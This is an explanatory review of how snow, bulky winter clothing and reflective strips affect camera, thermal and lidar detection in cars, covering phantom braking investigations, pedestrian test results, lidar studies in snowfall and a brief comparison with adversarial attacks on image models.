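Reporting an object that is not there matters most when the object appears to be in the vehicle's path, because the planning software, which chooses speed and direction, may brake or steer to avoid it. Schoder gives the example of a detector that labels a traffic cone as a fire hydrant. A hydrant implies a pavement, so the software could wrongly treat the road as ending there.

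Sudden braking endangers the people behind, especially cyclists and drivers who follow closely. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may wrongly identify an object and stop the vehicle. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler says most false activations are very short and reduce speed by five miles per hour. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes a smaller investigation of the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, with 187 reports and one crash.

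Many cases are less serious. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas without requiring any action. According to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, but the agency identified no collisions. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road.

None of these three documents mentions snow as a cause. Transport Canada doesn't mention it either in its recall notice for the 2024 Mazda CX-90, where it attributes false obstacles and needless braking to a software problem. Topalidou (2026) reports in *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint about sudden braking, and that the French Transport Ministry is looking into possible software or sensor faults.

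Robotaxis also brake needlessly. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises injury records that the news site TechCrunch examined. Some Zoox test drivers described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist. Waymo's test drivers were injured in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where snow is an unlikely explanation.

Norway is a better place to look for an effect of snow. *Phantom braking in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021), a survey of 3,415 Norwegian drivers, found that over 70% had experienced needless braking at least once. They associated it mainly with the shape of the road, oncoming traffic, and structures beside or above the road. Snow was not among these, which suggests it was not a leading trigger in cars of the time. But a driver who sees an empty road usually cannot tell what the car detected, and many cars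 combine a camera with radar, so such reports cannot show how often a camera detector mistook snow for an object.

### Why a higher threshold is not enough

Raising the confidence threshold removes real objects along with phantoms, as in the earlier example of ten cars on a snowy street. Snow can even give a phantom and a real object the same score. The heap and the snow-covered car both score 0.38, so any threshold that removes the heap also removes the car.

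The right balance between false detections and missed objects depends on the situation. On a quiet street at 30 km/h, braking for a phantom pedestrian is mostly a nuisance, while missing a real one could be fatal. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a sudden stop is dangerous in itself.

Lowering the confidence threshold may recover only some of the missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues checked whether detectors still produced any candidate box over an object after the background changed, however low the box's score. In the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lower thresholds recovered only part of the losses. If snow has a similar effect, a lower threshold lets in more phantom objects but cannot recover a car that has no candidate box. Some objects in snow do keep a box,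 since Ding and colleagues recovered large ones at a threshold of 0.01.

To reduce false detections without discarding weak detections of real objects, a detector has to give lower scores to unfamiliar things that merely resemble a known class. Some out-of-distribution training methods aim to achieve this.

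## Does heavy winter clothing make pedestrians harder to detect?

Heavy winter clothing probably makes some pedestrians harder to detect, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how many. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from tests of detectors on people whose limbs are hidden, and tests of cars' automatic brakes using dummies in different outfits.

### What winter clothes change

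A person in light clothes has a fairly regular outline, with a neck narrower than the head, arms that swing clear of the body and legs that separate at each step. A hood or scarf hides the narrowing at the neck. A long padded coat widens the body and covers the hips and knees, so only the shins show whether the wearer is walking. An umbrella can hide the whole head. If a detector relies on these parts, covering them could lower its score for "person", much as snow over the windows and lights lowers its score for "car".

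The color of clothing also affects how much a pedestrian contrasts with the background. A white coat stands out on dark asphalt but can blend into a snowbank, while a black coat is easy to see against snow and hard to see on an unlit road.

There are reasons to expect only a small effect. A coat leaves an upright shape of roughly human size, and it makes the person slightly larger in the image, which usually helps detection. Some training sets also include many coats. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset from 31 European cities that covers all four seasons, with clothing from light summer wear to long winter coats. But the older Caltech and KITTI pedestrian datasets each cover a single season, so a detector trained on them may have had few examples of coats.

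### Comparing summer with winter

EuroCity Persons studies how training-set size, darkness, region and labelling quality affect detectors, but its research questions do not include season or clothing. Its dataset still looks suitable for comparing the seasons, since it has more than 238,200 hand-labelled people in over 47,300 images.

A comparison between seasons would not isolate the effect of clothing, because other conditions change too. Winter days in some Scandinavian countries can have less than ten hours between sunrise and sunset (Ghari, Tourani and colleagues, 2024, *Pedestrian detection in low-light conditions*), so more of the winter images are dark. The sun is also lower, the ground may be white and the pavements may be less crowded. The 1–11% loss that Mahin and colleagues measured on people in snow does not separate the effect of clothing from these other conditions either.

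Age could also distort such a comparison. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of about 20 percentage points across four sets of street images. The gaps between men and women and between lighter and darker skin were close to 1 point or less. If parents wrap small children up more heavily than themselves, a simple comparison of people in coats with people in lighter clothes would partly measure age. The study also compared weather conditions, but it labelled people only by gender, age and skin tone.

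### Hidden legs and hidden faces

Detectors are much better at finding people whose faces are hidden than people whose legs are hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 people from a version of EuroCity Persons that marks 17 points on each body, from the ankles to the nose, and records whether each is visible. For each point, they calculated the difference between the miss rate (the share of labelled people missed) when the point was hidden and when it was visible.

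At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose, averaged over the body parts in each group. Results varied widely between detectors. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed only 5.6% of people overall, and a hidden lower-body joint added about 6 points to its miss rate.

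A hidden face had little effect on detection, which suggests that hoods and scarves matter less than long coats. The detectors missed people facing away from the camera, whose eyes and noses are also hidden, slightly less often than people facing it.

But the 21-point difference does not apply to coats. A joint counted as hidden if an object, another person or the pedestrian's own body blocked the view. Clothing was not included, so a knee under a coat probably counted as visible. Pedestrians with hidden legs are often standing behind a parked car, which hides the whole lower body and puts part of the car inside the person's bounding box, whereas a coat leaves a body-shaped area there. Several joints also tend to be hidden together, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

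The results for pose are more relevant to the effect of a coat. Khoshkdahan and colleagues classed legs as aligned if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were nearly parallel or met at or below the ankles. The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with aligned legs than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was also 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with an elbow bent by at least 90 degrees. A long coat can make a walking person look more like someone standing with legs together, and padded sleeves can merge with the body.

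If a coat affects detection mainly by hiding a person's stance, its effect may be several points, judging from these figures. This is a guess, because people who stand still may also differ in where they stand and how crowded the spot is. The differences kept the same direction when the researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, so small, distant pedestrians do not explain them.

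People crossing the road usually appear side-on to the driver. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than those facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than those facing away. The gap between the legs is also clearest from the side, and a long coat would cover much of it.

In many of these misses, the detector finds the pedestrian but discards the detection because its confidence score is below the threshold, as also happens with some snow-covered objects. For YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.7 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25 but by only 13.2 points with no threshold.

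Another 25 training passes through street images of pedestrians also reduced the ankle difference at the 0.25 threshold to 20.9 points and the difference for aligned legs from 11.4 to 5.4 points. But the overall miss rate at that threshold rose slightly, from 19.8% to 22.9%.

### Dummies in hats and jackets

Canadian engineers have tested winter clothes more directly, with production cars on a track. They used the jointed adult and child dummies that safety organisations use to test automatic emergency braking, then repeated some runs with added hats, jackets, a backpack or an umbrella. The dummy moved at the same speed along the same path each time. The engineers recorded whether the car avoided the dummy and how long before the expected collision the warning sounded.

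A hat and jacket on the adult dummy had no consistent effect. Two of the four cars did at least as well as with the plain dummy, while the other two warned later and hit the dummy more often. With a dark jacket and backpack, all three cars tested warned earlier than for the plain dummy, but one still hit it in all five runs. When an umbrella was added to the jacket and backpack, all five cars tested had more collisions. On the child dummy, a hat, blue jacket and backpack delayed the warning in four of five cars. The colour of the clothing made no significant difference.

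The engineers tested snow on the ground separately. Against a snowy background, four of five cars hit the adult dummy more often than they did against asphalt, and three of four hit the child dummy more often. The engineers had prepared the track for good braking, so slippery ground probably doesn't explain the extra collisions. The background may therefore matter at least as much as a jacket.

These tests separate the effect of clothing from the effects of light and weather, which is rarely possible with street images. But each set-up had only about five runs per car, and a jacket on a slim dummy may be much less bulky than a knee-length padded coat. Before giving a warning, the car may also combine camera and radar data, track the object for several frames and wait until a collision seems likely. The tests therefore measured the response of the whole braking system, and a late warning need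 not mean that the camera detector missed the dummy.

### Reflective clothing at night

The best evidence that clothing alone can make a production car's pedestrian braking fail concerns reflective strips. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. Each car approached a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h in the dark. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

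The researchers also ran the tests with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level recommended for crossings in the US. The table gives the average speed reduction before the car reached the dummy, with low-beam headlights, as listed in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A complete stop counts as 100%.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
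|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

In the 20 lux rows, which are the most informative, both cars slowed for the dummy in plain black, but neither slowed when it wore the strips. The lighting and the dummy's movement were the same, so the strips must have made the difference. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, which shows that the failure is not inevitable. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't slow for the dummy with strips had radar.

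Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered bright, separate pieces instead of a whole person. This would fit with how detectors rely on familiar shapes, but the manufacturers' software is closed and nobody has confirmed it. Each average also comes from at most six runs, and the researchers did no statistical tests.

Clothing colour had no consistent effect in the dark. The Honda did much better with white clothes under street lighting, while under 20 lux the Mazda slowed much less for white than for black. Neither result shows what would happen on a snowy road, where the background would also be white.

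*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reports similar tests on four newer cars, using a dummy dressed either in ordinary clothes or in the fluorescent high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. By day, the cars performed no worse when the dummy wore the high-visibility clothes. At night, without street lighting, a 2024 Honda Accord braked for the dummy in ordinary clothes in three of five runs and avoided it in two. When the dummy wore the high-visibility clothes, the Accord gave no warning and hit it at full speed in all five runs. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, whichever clothes it wore.

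The difference between the day and night results suggests that the strips cause trouble by reflecting headlight beams. A winter jacket with reflective trim could cause the same problem on a dark afternoon. But these tests provide little evidence about bulky clothing, because a padded coat without reflective material creates no bright pattern and, unlike the strips, changes the wearer's outline.

Standard tests may miss weaknesses of this kind. In the usual IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for a dummy's appearance may encourage systems that work only for a narrow range of pedestrians. The European safety programme Euro NCAP is adding more varied conditions to its tests from 2026. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues report in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* that the first version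 changes only one condition at a time from the 2023 tests. Their own proposals, which draw on crash records, focus more on street furniture, other road users and blocked views than on clothing.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they can detect people in the dark without headlights. In winter, insulating clothes keep heat in and make the body's outer surface cooler, but cold surroundings make the heat that escapes stand out more.

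A simple heat-flow calculation shows how the two combine. Heat passes from the skin through the coat and then through a thin layer of air outside it. If the coat resists heat flow c times as much as that air layer, the temperatures are related by:

- coat surface − air = (skin − air) / (1 + c)

If skin is at 33 °C, the surface of a thick coat with c = 3 is 3 °C warmer than the air in a 21 °C room and about 11 °C warmer than the air outdoors at −10 °C. A thin shirt with c = 0.5 would be 8 °C warmer than the air in the same room. On these figures, a coat greatly reduces contrast indoors, but its wearer may stand out more on a freezing street than a person in a shirt does indoors. The calculation leaves out that wind cools the coat, skin gets colder outdoors, and walls and parked cars may not be at air temperature.

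The indoor half of this claim has some experimental support. In *Multi-Person Localization Based on a Thermopile Array Sensor with Machine Learning*, Klir, Lerch and colleagues (2025) mounted a heat sensor with only 32 × 32 pixels on an office ceiling and trained two detectors, YOLOv5m and DETR, to find people in its images. The table gives each detector's AP50 for people in spring clothes, in a thick winter jacket, and in the jacket with a hat.

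| Clothing | Images | YOLOv5m | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring clothes | 425 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| Winter jacket | 151 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Winter jacket and hat | 51 | 51.5 | 26.7 |

The jacket lowered detection scores by 7 to 9 points, and the hat lowered them far more. The volunteers in the training images had worn clothes for all four seasons, so the detectors were trained on some winter clothing.

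These numbers are a poor guide to how well a car's thermal camera would detect pedestrians. Seen from the ceiling, the head is the nearest and most exposed part of the body, and a hat covers most of it. A car's camera captures the face and legs, usually at a much higher resolution. The people in the test were also indoors, where, according to the calculation, a coat has the least contrast.

No matching roadside measurement appears to exist. Some of the thermal datasets that Ghari and colleagues list could support a rough first estimate. One, recorded in four European countries, has 110,000 frames and includes the outside temperature, so researchers could compare miss rates on cold and mild days. They also list a dataset from Keimyung University in South Korea that contains only summer nights, so a detector trained on it would have no examples of people in winter coats.

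### An experiment with the same people in different clothes

No published study seems to isolate the effect of bulky clothing on a camera detector. Doing so would require images of the same people in the same poses and scenes, with and without winter clothes. Volunteers could walk along a marked line past a parked test car, once in light clothes and once in a padded coat, with the order varied between people. They would then repeat the walk with a hood and scarf added, and again with an umbrella. Researchers would match the images by distance and leg position so that each pair differed only in clothing.

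The test should vary colour and background independently of bulk. If every heavy coat were black and every thin jacket blue, a difference in detection could come from either bulk or contrast. Each garment should therefore come in a pale and a dark version, and the volunteers should repeat the walks on bare and snow-covered ground under similar lighting. Many images should show people far away or partly hidden, because a good detector may find everyone at close range whatever they wear.

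Suppose that a detector finds the person only in light clothes in 60 of 1,000 pairs, only in heavy clothes in 20, and gives the same result for both outfits in the rest. Heavy clothes then raise the miss rate by (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. Images of the same person are not independent, so the researchers would have to estimate the uncertainty from differences between people, and a few dozen volunteers would be more useful than thousands of frames of three people. They should also save the score of the best candidate box over each person to find out whether a coat removes the box or only lowers its score below the threshold.

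Labeling clothing in existing images would be an easier first step. Li and colleagues had two people independently label the age and gender of pedestrians in street images, and the two mostly agreed. It should be possible to label long coats, hoods and umbrellas the same way. Researchers could then compare how well detectors find people with and without heavy coats who are similar in age, size, pose and lighting, although the two groups might still differ in other ways.

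## Does snow on a vehicle also mislead lidar?

Snow lying on a vehicle seems to cause fewer problems for lidar than for cameras, and may even make the vehicle easier to detect. Falling snow makes detection harder, because flakes add stray points to a scan and block or weaken real ones. Winter scans usually contain both, so the evidence is hard to interpret. In a comparison of snowy and clear drives in the same area, a lidar detector did clearly worse in snow. In another study comparing lighter and heavier snowfall, detectors did better in heavier snow.

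### What falling snow does to a laser pulse

Each point in a lidar scan comes from the echo of a short pulse of infrared light. Many lidar detectors divide the space around the vehicle into small 3D cells, called voxels, and compute features from the points in each cell. Detection depends most on the number and arrangement of the points on an object, so a white background matters much less than it does for a camera.

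Farhani, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions*, give a formula for the strength of an echo from a target at distance R. Without a correction for very close targets, it is:

- echo strength = C × reflectivity × e^(−2αR) / R²

C is a constant for the sensor, and α is the rate at which the air removes light from the beam. The exponent contains a 2 because the light travels the distance twice. In clear air, α is about 0.0000015 per metre, so the loss over 100 metres is negligible. Falling snow raises α. At an illustrative value of 0.01 per metre, a car 50 metres away returns 37% of the light it would return in clear air, and one 100 metres away returns 14%. An echo too weak to distinguish from the sensor's background noise produces no point, so distant cars tend to lose points first.

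Flakes also produce their own echoes. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) modelled each flake as a small sphere that reflects the part of the beam it blocks. The simulated sensor keeps only the strongest echo from each pulse. Suppose a flake 5 metres away blocks 1% of the beam, a car 50 metres away receives the other 99%, and both reflect light equally well. The flake's echo is proportional to 0.01/5², or 0.000400, and the car's to 0.99/50², or 0.000396. The flake's echo is slightly stronger, so the scan gains a stray point at 5 metres and loses a point on the car.

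Farhani and colleagues found these stray points mostly within 10 metres of the sensor on a drive through heavy snow. They then added simulated snow to a clear scan and ran a ready-made program that assigns a class to every point. The program had trouble separating a nearby car from the flakes around it. This was a single example, and the program had already mislabelled parts of the cars in the clear scan, probably because it was trained on data from a different lidar.

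Hahner and colleagues ran a larger test with real snow. They trained seven detectors on clear scans from STF, a European dataset, and tested them on 1,816 clear scans, 2,512 with light snowfall and 1,404 with heavy snowfall. The best detector, PV-RCNN, scored 45.4 AP on cars in clear weather, 41.1 in light snow and 39.7 in heavy snow. The other six also got worse at each step, and the total loss ranged from 5.1 to 7.4 points.

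Cars in the clear scans were slightly closer on average, which exaggerates the loss. But a car needed at least one lidar point to receive a label, so a car that heavy snow hid completely did not count as a miss, which understates the loss.

Snow on the sensor itself can block its view completely. *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) describes tests at Ontario Tech University in Canada with a car lidar behind a plexiglass window. A snow gun sprayed the window until the lidar could no longer detect its target. The lidar lost points on the target faster in dry snow, at about −15 °C, than in wet snow, at about −5 °C, even though a larger share of the wet snow stuck to the window. Doubling the flow from the snow gun made the visible area of the target shrink about 38% faster. Because the tests combined flakes in the air with snow on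 the window, they do not show how much each contributed.

### How snow on a car changes its echoes

Snow on a car makes it larger and covers shiny paint with a matt surface. Smooth paint reflects much of the laser light as a mirror would, so a pulse that hits the bonnet at a shallow angle tends to bounce away from the sensor. Snow scatters light in many directions, including back towards the sensor. For an ideally matt surface, the echo is proportional to the cosine of the angle by which the surface is turned away from the sensor, so at 60 degrees it is still half as strong as head-on.

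The increase in size probably has a modest effect. When a car is seen from behind, the number of lidar points on it is roughly proportional to its visible area. Snow 15 cm deep on the roof of a car 1.5 metres high adds 10% to its height, and so about 10% to the number of points. The change in surface could add more points, especially on the bonnet and on the windows, since clean glass lets much of the light through.

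The new shape is unlikely to cause a miss by itself. If a detector's box includes the 15 cm of snow on a car 1.5 m tall but the hand-marked box does not, and the boxes otherwise match, their intersection over union is 1.5/1.65, or 0.91. With 40 cm of snow it is still 0.79, above the 0.7 that the KITTI benchmark requires for cars.

In *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), Yang and Bos tested the two effects by scanning clean and snow-covered vehicles with four different lidars. The snow-covered vehicles had more points and returned stronger echoes, particularly from surfaces at steep angles to the beam and at long range. This is the most direct evidence that lying snow helps lidar, because the experiment compared the vehicles themselves and not the weather around them. But it measured only points and echo strength, and did not test whether a detector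 finds more of the vehicles. Yang and Bos also don't give the sizes of the effects in their summary of the results.

### The same roads with and without snow

To measure the overall effect of winter weather, researchers need snowy and clear scans that differ in little else. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) introduces CADC+, a dataset that meets this need by adding clear drives to the Canadian CADC dataset. The Waterloo team had more than 400 unused clear recordings from the same car, made on four days in 2018. For each of the 74 labelled snowy sequences, they looked for a clear one on the same road, preferably in the same direction and lane.

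The match is close for 53 of the 74 sequences. For 15 others, the researchers chose a similar place, such as a different car park. For the remaining six, they matched the kind of road users. For example, they paired a busy crossing on the university campus with a busy city crossing. The clear drives also have fewer stationary cars and faster traffic.

The team could afford to label only about 30% of the new scans. They labelled every clear test scan by hand but only every tenth training scan, and thinned the labels on the snowy training scans to match. They then trained VoxelNeXt, a voxel-based detector, to find cars in five successive scans combined. They trained a first version on the hand-made labels alone, used it to label the remaining training scans, and trained a second version on both sets of labels. The table gives AP at the easier of two difficulty levels.

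| Training scans | Labels | AP on snowy scans | AP on clear scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | human | 64.16 | 73.51 |
| Snowy | human | 67.39 | 69.16 |
| Clear | human and automatic | 67.88 | 74.46 |
| Snowy | human and automatic | 70.78 | 73.06 |

With human labels only, the detector trained on clear scans scores 9.4 points lower on snowy scans than on clear ones. Training on snowy scans recovers 3.2 of those points, about a third.

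Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to a mixture of noise and unfamiliarity. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from information missing from the scan. If flakes block most of the pulses aimed at a distant car, training cannot restore the missing points. Unfamiliarity, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in the training data, so a detector can overcome it by learning from snowy examples.

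The table supports both parts of this explanation. Training on snowy scans improves the results on them, which is a sign that unfamiliarity is part of the problem. But even the detector trained only on snowy scans does better on clear scans (69.16) than on snowy ones (67.39), which suggests that snowy scans are also harder in themselves.

Noise does not explain the whole remaining gap, however. With human labels, the snow-trained detector scores 6.1 points lower on snowy scans than the clear-trained detector does on clear scans. Adding the automatic labels shrinks that gap to 3.7 points. Extra training data cannot restore missing information, so part of the 6.1 points must have had another cause. Differences in cars and traffic between the two test sets could account for some of what is left.

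The researchers varied the share of training labels that came from snowy scans while keeping the total number about the same. Results on snow were best at about 75% snowy data, perhaps because snow barely affects some cars in the snowy test scans. With automatic labels, an equal mix came close to the best score in both kinds of weather.

### Better detection in heavier snow

Yang and Bos obtained a more surprising result with WADS-3D, which adds 3D boxes to scans from the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS). Their university recorded WADS in very heavy snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. WADS-3D contains 2,050 full-circle scans. They used each scan twice, rotating it for a second forward view, which gave 4,100 frames and 30,104 labelled cars. Snowflakes account for an average of 9% of the points in the forward view, and 28% in the worst frame.

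The researchers took five detectors trained on clear KITTI scans and tested them without adjustment. They ranked the frames by the number of points a snow filter identified as flakes, then divided them into groups with similar numbers of cars. Average precision rose with snowfall for all five detectors.

When Yang and Bos removed the snowflakes from the scans, AP rose by a further 6.72 points on average, but the heavier-snow groups still scored higher. Something other than the flakes must have made the cars in those scans easier to detect.

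The improvement with heavier snow came mainly from detectors missing fewer real cars. The number of false positives, most of them phantom detections, went up and down without a steady trend.

Yang and Bos then examined which properties of a car and its surroundings best predicted whether a detector would find it. The best predictors were the number of lidar points on the car and its distance, while snowfall had almost no predictive value of its own. The average number of points per car rose with snowfall, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Average distance showed no significant trend with snowfall, so the increase was not due to cars being closer in heavy snow.

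The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares averages for groups of frames, and there were apparently only ten groups, judging from the reported significance level. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual cars, and successive frames often show the same parked cars. A few streets with large or well-placed cars could therefore strongly influence the result.

Yang and Bos offer three possible explanations for the trend:

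- Snow smooths hedges, verges and other clutter, so cars stand out more.
- Some flakes are so close to a car that the lidar cannot separate them from it, and they count as points on the car.
- Snow on the car makes its surface scatter more light back.

Their experiment with clean and snow-covered vehicles supports the last explanation and the increase in size, but it does not rule out the other two explanations. Smoother surroundings would not add points to a car but could make it easier to detect. Flakes beside a car would add points, and a filter could miss some of them because they are so close to the car's surface.

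### Removing snow from the scan

If flakes are the problem, a filter can delete them before the detector runs. A common one, DROR (dynamic radius outlier removal), deletes any point that has too few neighbours within a radius that grows with distance, because points on distant objects lie further apart. Kurup and Bos's *DSOR* (2021), which introduces a rival filter, reports that DROR is accurate but leaves too many flakes behind in very heavy snow.

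DROR also deletes real points. In tests by Hahner and colleagues, it lowered the scores of all seven detectors by 0.3 to 1.5 points in heavy snow and by 2.7 to 4.5 points in clear weather, when there were no flakes to remove. Farhani and colleagues point out that no filter of this kind can restore an echo that was too weak to register.

Tang and colleagues tested whether filtered snowy scans could replace clear ones in training. They filtered the scans with DROR and with LiSnowNet, a neural network that learns to remove snow. With human labels only, the resulting detectors scored 66.80 and 68.82 on clear scans, below both the detector trained on real clear scans (73.51) and the one trained on unfiltered snowy scans (69.16). The filtered scans evidently did not look much like clear ones. Filtering does not restore missing points, and neither method removes the snow lying on cars and roads.

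These results are compatible with the 6.72 points that Yang and Bos gained, because the experiments differ. Tang and colleagues filtered the training scans and left the snowy test scans unfiltered. Yang and Bos filtered the test scans, which made them more like the clear scans their detectors were trained on. Their filter also had a second stage that identifies the weak echoes typical of snowflakes, so it may have kept more of the real points on distant cars.

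Filtering brought almost no benefit when Yang and Bos repeated the test on CADC. They suggest that detectors can handle a moderate number of flakes and need a filter only in extreme snow. That is plausible, since flakes make up a smaller share of the points in CADC. But training could also explain part of the result, because Yang and Bos had trained these detectors further on Canadian scans, while the detectors in the Michigan test were trained only on German ones.

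### Why the two studies seem to disagree

CADC+ shows detection getting worse in snow, and WADS-3D shows it improving with more snow. Both can be true because they make different comparisons. WADS-3D has no clear-weather scans, so it can only compare heavier snow with lighter snow. A detector might score 70 in clear weather, 55 in moderate snowfall and 60 in a storm that leaves thick snow on every parked car. Both snow scores would be lower than the clear-weather score, even though detection improved as the snow got heavier.

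The findings on points per car are harder to reconcile. Tang and colleagues found almost the same distribution of points per car in the clear and snowy halves of CADC+. Yang and Bos, using only the snowy half, found that points per car rose with snowfall, with a correlation of 0.73. If lying snow adds points, one might expect more points per car in the snowy half than in the clear half.

The effects may cancel out on average, because flakes remove points from cars while snow on the cars adds them. The added points may also be too few to notice in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. They plotted points per car on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, where the 10% increase estimated above for a snowy roof would shift the curve by only about 1% of the graph's width.

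The clear drives may also include snow-covered cars. Tang and colleagues chose recordings from the same winter period to keep roads and traffic similar, and some were recorded only a day before or after a snowy drive. Snow can stay on a parked car for days after the sky clears. CADC+ would then mainly measure the effect of falling snow and provide little evidence about snow on vehicles.

The trend that Yang and Bos found could also have other causes. CADC was recorded on only three days, so heavy snowfall may coincide with particular streets where cars were parked closer to the road. Yang and Bos checked distance for WADS-3D but report no such trend for CADC.

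Labelling could produce a similar pattern. People may not recognise a car that has lost nearly all its points in a snowstorm, and so may never label it. The labelled cars in the heaviest snow would then be those that kept the most points, which would raise both the average number of points and the detection rate. The stable average distance in WADS-3D is some evidence against this explanation, since distant cars should disappear first, but it does not rule it out.

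Hahner and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, because their detectors did worse in heavy snowfall than in light. The STF scans may contain more moving traffic, which sheds snow, and fewer cars left standing in a storm. STF also has lighter snowfall than CADC and WADS, according to Tang and colleagues. The ranking of detectors also differed between the studies. A version of the voxel-based detector SECOND did best for Yang and Bos, while the standard version came sixth of seven in heavy snow on STF.

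The harm from falling snow is well supported, since it follows from the physics and appears in several datasets. Snow on a car probably adds lidar points, judging by the experiment with clean and covered vehicles. It is still uncertain whether these extra points help a detector find more snow-covered cars on the road, because no driving dataset has scans of the same cars with and without snow.

### Pedestrians in lidar scans

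None of the evidence on lying snow is about pedestrians. Yang and Bos left them out of WADS-3D because there were too few in the snowy scenes. CADC+ has over 16,000 labelled pedestrians in each half, but Tang and colleagues trained their detectors only on cars.

Hahner and colleagues report that PV-RCNN scored 19.0 AP on pedestrians in clear weather, 19.3 in light snowfall and 16.5 to 16.8 in heavy snowfall (two of their tables differ slightly). Heavy snowfall thus lowered the score by 11% to 13%, about the same proportion as for cars. The scores are low even in clear weather, and the researchers did not record what people were wearing.

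Snow may help less with people than with cars. Most clothing is already matt, so a layer of snow changes it less than it changes shiny paint, and people shake or brush the snow off. People also return fewer lidar points than cars. At 30 metres, the beams of the lidar used for WADS-3D are about 27 cm apart vertically and 9 cm horizontally, which puts roughly 110 points on the back of a car and about 35 on an adult. A padded coat that made the person 10 cm wider would add at most seven points. Yang and Bos plan to test whether snow cover helps lidar detect small targets such as pedestrians, or whether the weakening of the pulses outweighs any gain.

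## How do these failures differ from adversarial attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model make a mistake, usually by searching for a small change to an ordinary image. Snow on a parked car is accidental, and it changes far more of the image than a typical attack does. Both can make a model confidently wrong, often because it relies on cues that are not essential to the object. But training a model to resist attacks does not reliably protect it against snow.

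### How an attacker searches for an error

The search looks for the change that does the most damage within a fixed limit. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, give its standard form:

- maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is the correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, must not exceed the limit ε. A common method calculates how each pixel value affects the loss, shifts all the values slightly to raise the loss, and shrinks the change if it exceeds the limit. It repeats these steps, often ten or twenty times. With a typical limit of 8/255, each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8, which people barely notice.

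Snow usually changes a picture much more than an adversarial attack does. Kireev and colleagues measured the size of the change, ‖δ‖, for artificial snow on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, as the square root of the summed squared differences. It ranged from 2.9 for the lightest snow to 12.2 for the heaviest, while the limit on ‖δ‖ that worked best in their own training was 0.1. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, 12.2 changes each value by about 22% of its full range, and 0.1 by less than 0.2%.

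However, the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. Strong artificial brightening changes these pictures even more than heavy snow does, yet an ordinary classifier recognised 93.3% of brightened pictures, averaged over five strengths, compared with 95.1% of unaltered ones. Michaelis and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors. Brightening alters every pixel but leaves local structure intact, whereas noise in a few pixels can do drastic damage. Unlike snow, which hides parts of a car, an attacker can cause an error without hiding anything.

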